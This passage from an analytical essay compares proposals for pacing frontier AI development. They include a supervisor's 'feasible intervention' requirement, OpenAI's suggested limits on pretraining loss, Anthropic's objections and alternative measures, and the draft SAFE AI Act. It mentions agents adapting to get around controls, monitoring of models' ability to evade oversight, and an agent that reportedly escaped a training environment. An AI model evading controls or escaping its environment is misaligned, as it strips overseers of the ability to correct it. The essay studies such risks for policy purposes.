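Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still occurs after the agents adapt, and service is the useful work that continues. The proposal requires at least one authorised intervention to remain feasible at every step of the group's growth, which protects the supervisor's options rather than the agents'.

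Suppose the risk limit ε is 1 per cent and the minimum service u is 90 per cent of normal deliveries elsewhere. Withholding routes might have a risk of 0.5 per cent at first, but 40 per cent once the agents have stored the old routes. A gate that checks every dispatch for a current permit might keep the risk at 0.5 per cent and service at 92 per cent. If the operator installs and tests the gate before the agents learn to get around the first control, the operator always has a feasible intervention. Shutting everything down doesn't count because it provides no service, so this requirement is stricter than RiskGate's, which always allows stopping.

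The requirement has the same form as the viability kernel, in which there must always be an allowed action that keeps the system within bounds. Han and Boyle cite viability theory for this logic but don't use it to prove a theorem. They have no equation for how the agents learn, so nobody can calculate which update will remove the last feasible intervention.

One could turn their idea into a barrier function by defining h as ε minus the lowest risk that any intervention achieves while service stays above u. With the gate in place, h is 0.5 percentage points. A retained fraction of 0.8 would block any update that raised the lowest risk above 0.6 per cent. The obstacle is measuring h, because tests cover only the adaptations that somebody tried.

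Han and Boyle also distinguish a control that works from one that the supervisor has good reason to trust. If the records omit a delegation of authority, the gate may still work, but the supervisor can't establish that from the records. They propose a record for each control that lists its assumptions and the events that should trigger a new check, such as a new delegation. They would let a supervisor impose a restriction at once but require new evidence and independent approval to lift it. When the agents belong to several organisations, there may be no supervisor who can reach them all, and Han and Boyle leave that problem open.

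### Perplexity as a limit

The public debate has centred on a simpler measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed limits based on it. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

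perplexity = exp(loss)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and that models began to solve open mathematics problems once this loss fell to about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

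Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

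Even with a number, this would be a series of ceilings with no limit on how fast a laboratory could approach each one. If the limit were a loss of 0.70 and today's loss were 0.76, a laboratory could use up the whole margin of 0.06 in one training run. A barrier condition that required laboratories to keep at least 80% of the remaining margin each quarter would hold the loss at or above 0.748 for the first three months.

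Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's figures, including scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

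| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A barrier on loss would have shown no change between GPT-4o and o1, and it would have placed GPT-4.5 closer to the limit than the more capable o3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between loss and capability may be different now, but loss is still the wrong quantity to measure.

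Kaplan's second objection is that laboratories could game the number by changing their training setup or the format of the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each laboratory also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss across laboratories but not its levels.

Supporters have answers to some of these objections. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so loss need not be the only measure. Pachocki argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at the evaluator METR doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute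 alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would cover these gains, which a power cap would miss.

OpenAI also argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories fall behind. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said that the pause hurt its competitive position. A laboratory can therefore pause its own work, but competition gives it a reason to resume early.

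### Who can check the measurements

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

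Giving an evaluator access doesn't by itself let the public verify the results. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern for anyone who wants to slow the race, but such redactions mean that rival laboratories would have to trust limits they can't check themselves.

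### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, comes closest to limiting the rate of AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Two competing bills don't address the pace directly. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

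Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation that include a speed limit, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

Hashim and colleagues support the draft but call its timing its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. By the time the rate limit applied, a regulator might therefore find it harder to tell whether a company was obeying it.

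The table sets the proposals against the four requirements.

| Proposal | Measurable state | Model of how it changes | Input that can slow it | Authority to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Partly: power and benchmark scores | Equations with unknown constants | Power cap, throttle, gate, with no proof that they suffice | Whoever runs the computers |
| Boundaries on authority | Permissions yes, impact no | Assumed drift towards AI control | Refusing approval | Human institutions under pressure to yield |
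| Feasible intervention | Only for the adaptations tested | None | Any control that still works | A supervisor, if one can reach every agent |
| Perplexity limits | Yes, within one laboratory | Forecasts for pretraining only | Stopping a training run | Each laboratory over itself |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet chosen | None | Emergency halting order | Commerce Secretary, if Congress passes it |

Stopping all training comes closest to halting AI development completely, but capabilities could still grow. Developers can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, and a laboratory that stops training has no control over one that continues. Similarly, a halting order under US law would not stop developers abroad.

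The proposals also do not settle where the edge of the safe set should be. For a car, the stopping distance determines it. OpenAI would tie its first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which at least gives a reason to stop at a particular point. But nobody has shown at what level of loss, or of any other measure, monitoring would fail, so a regulator could not yet calculate the remaining margin.
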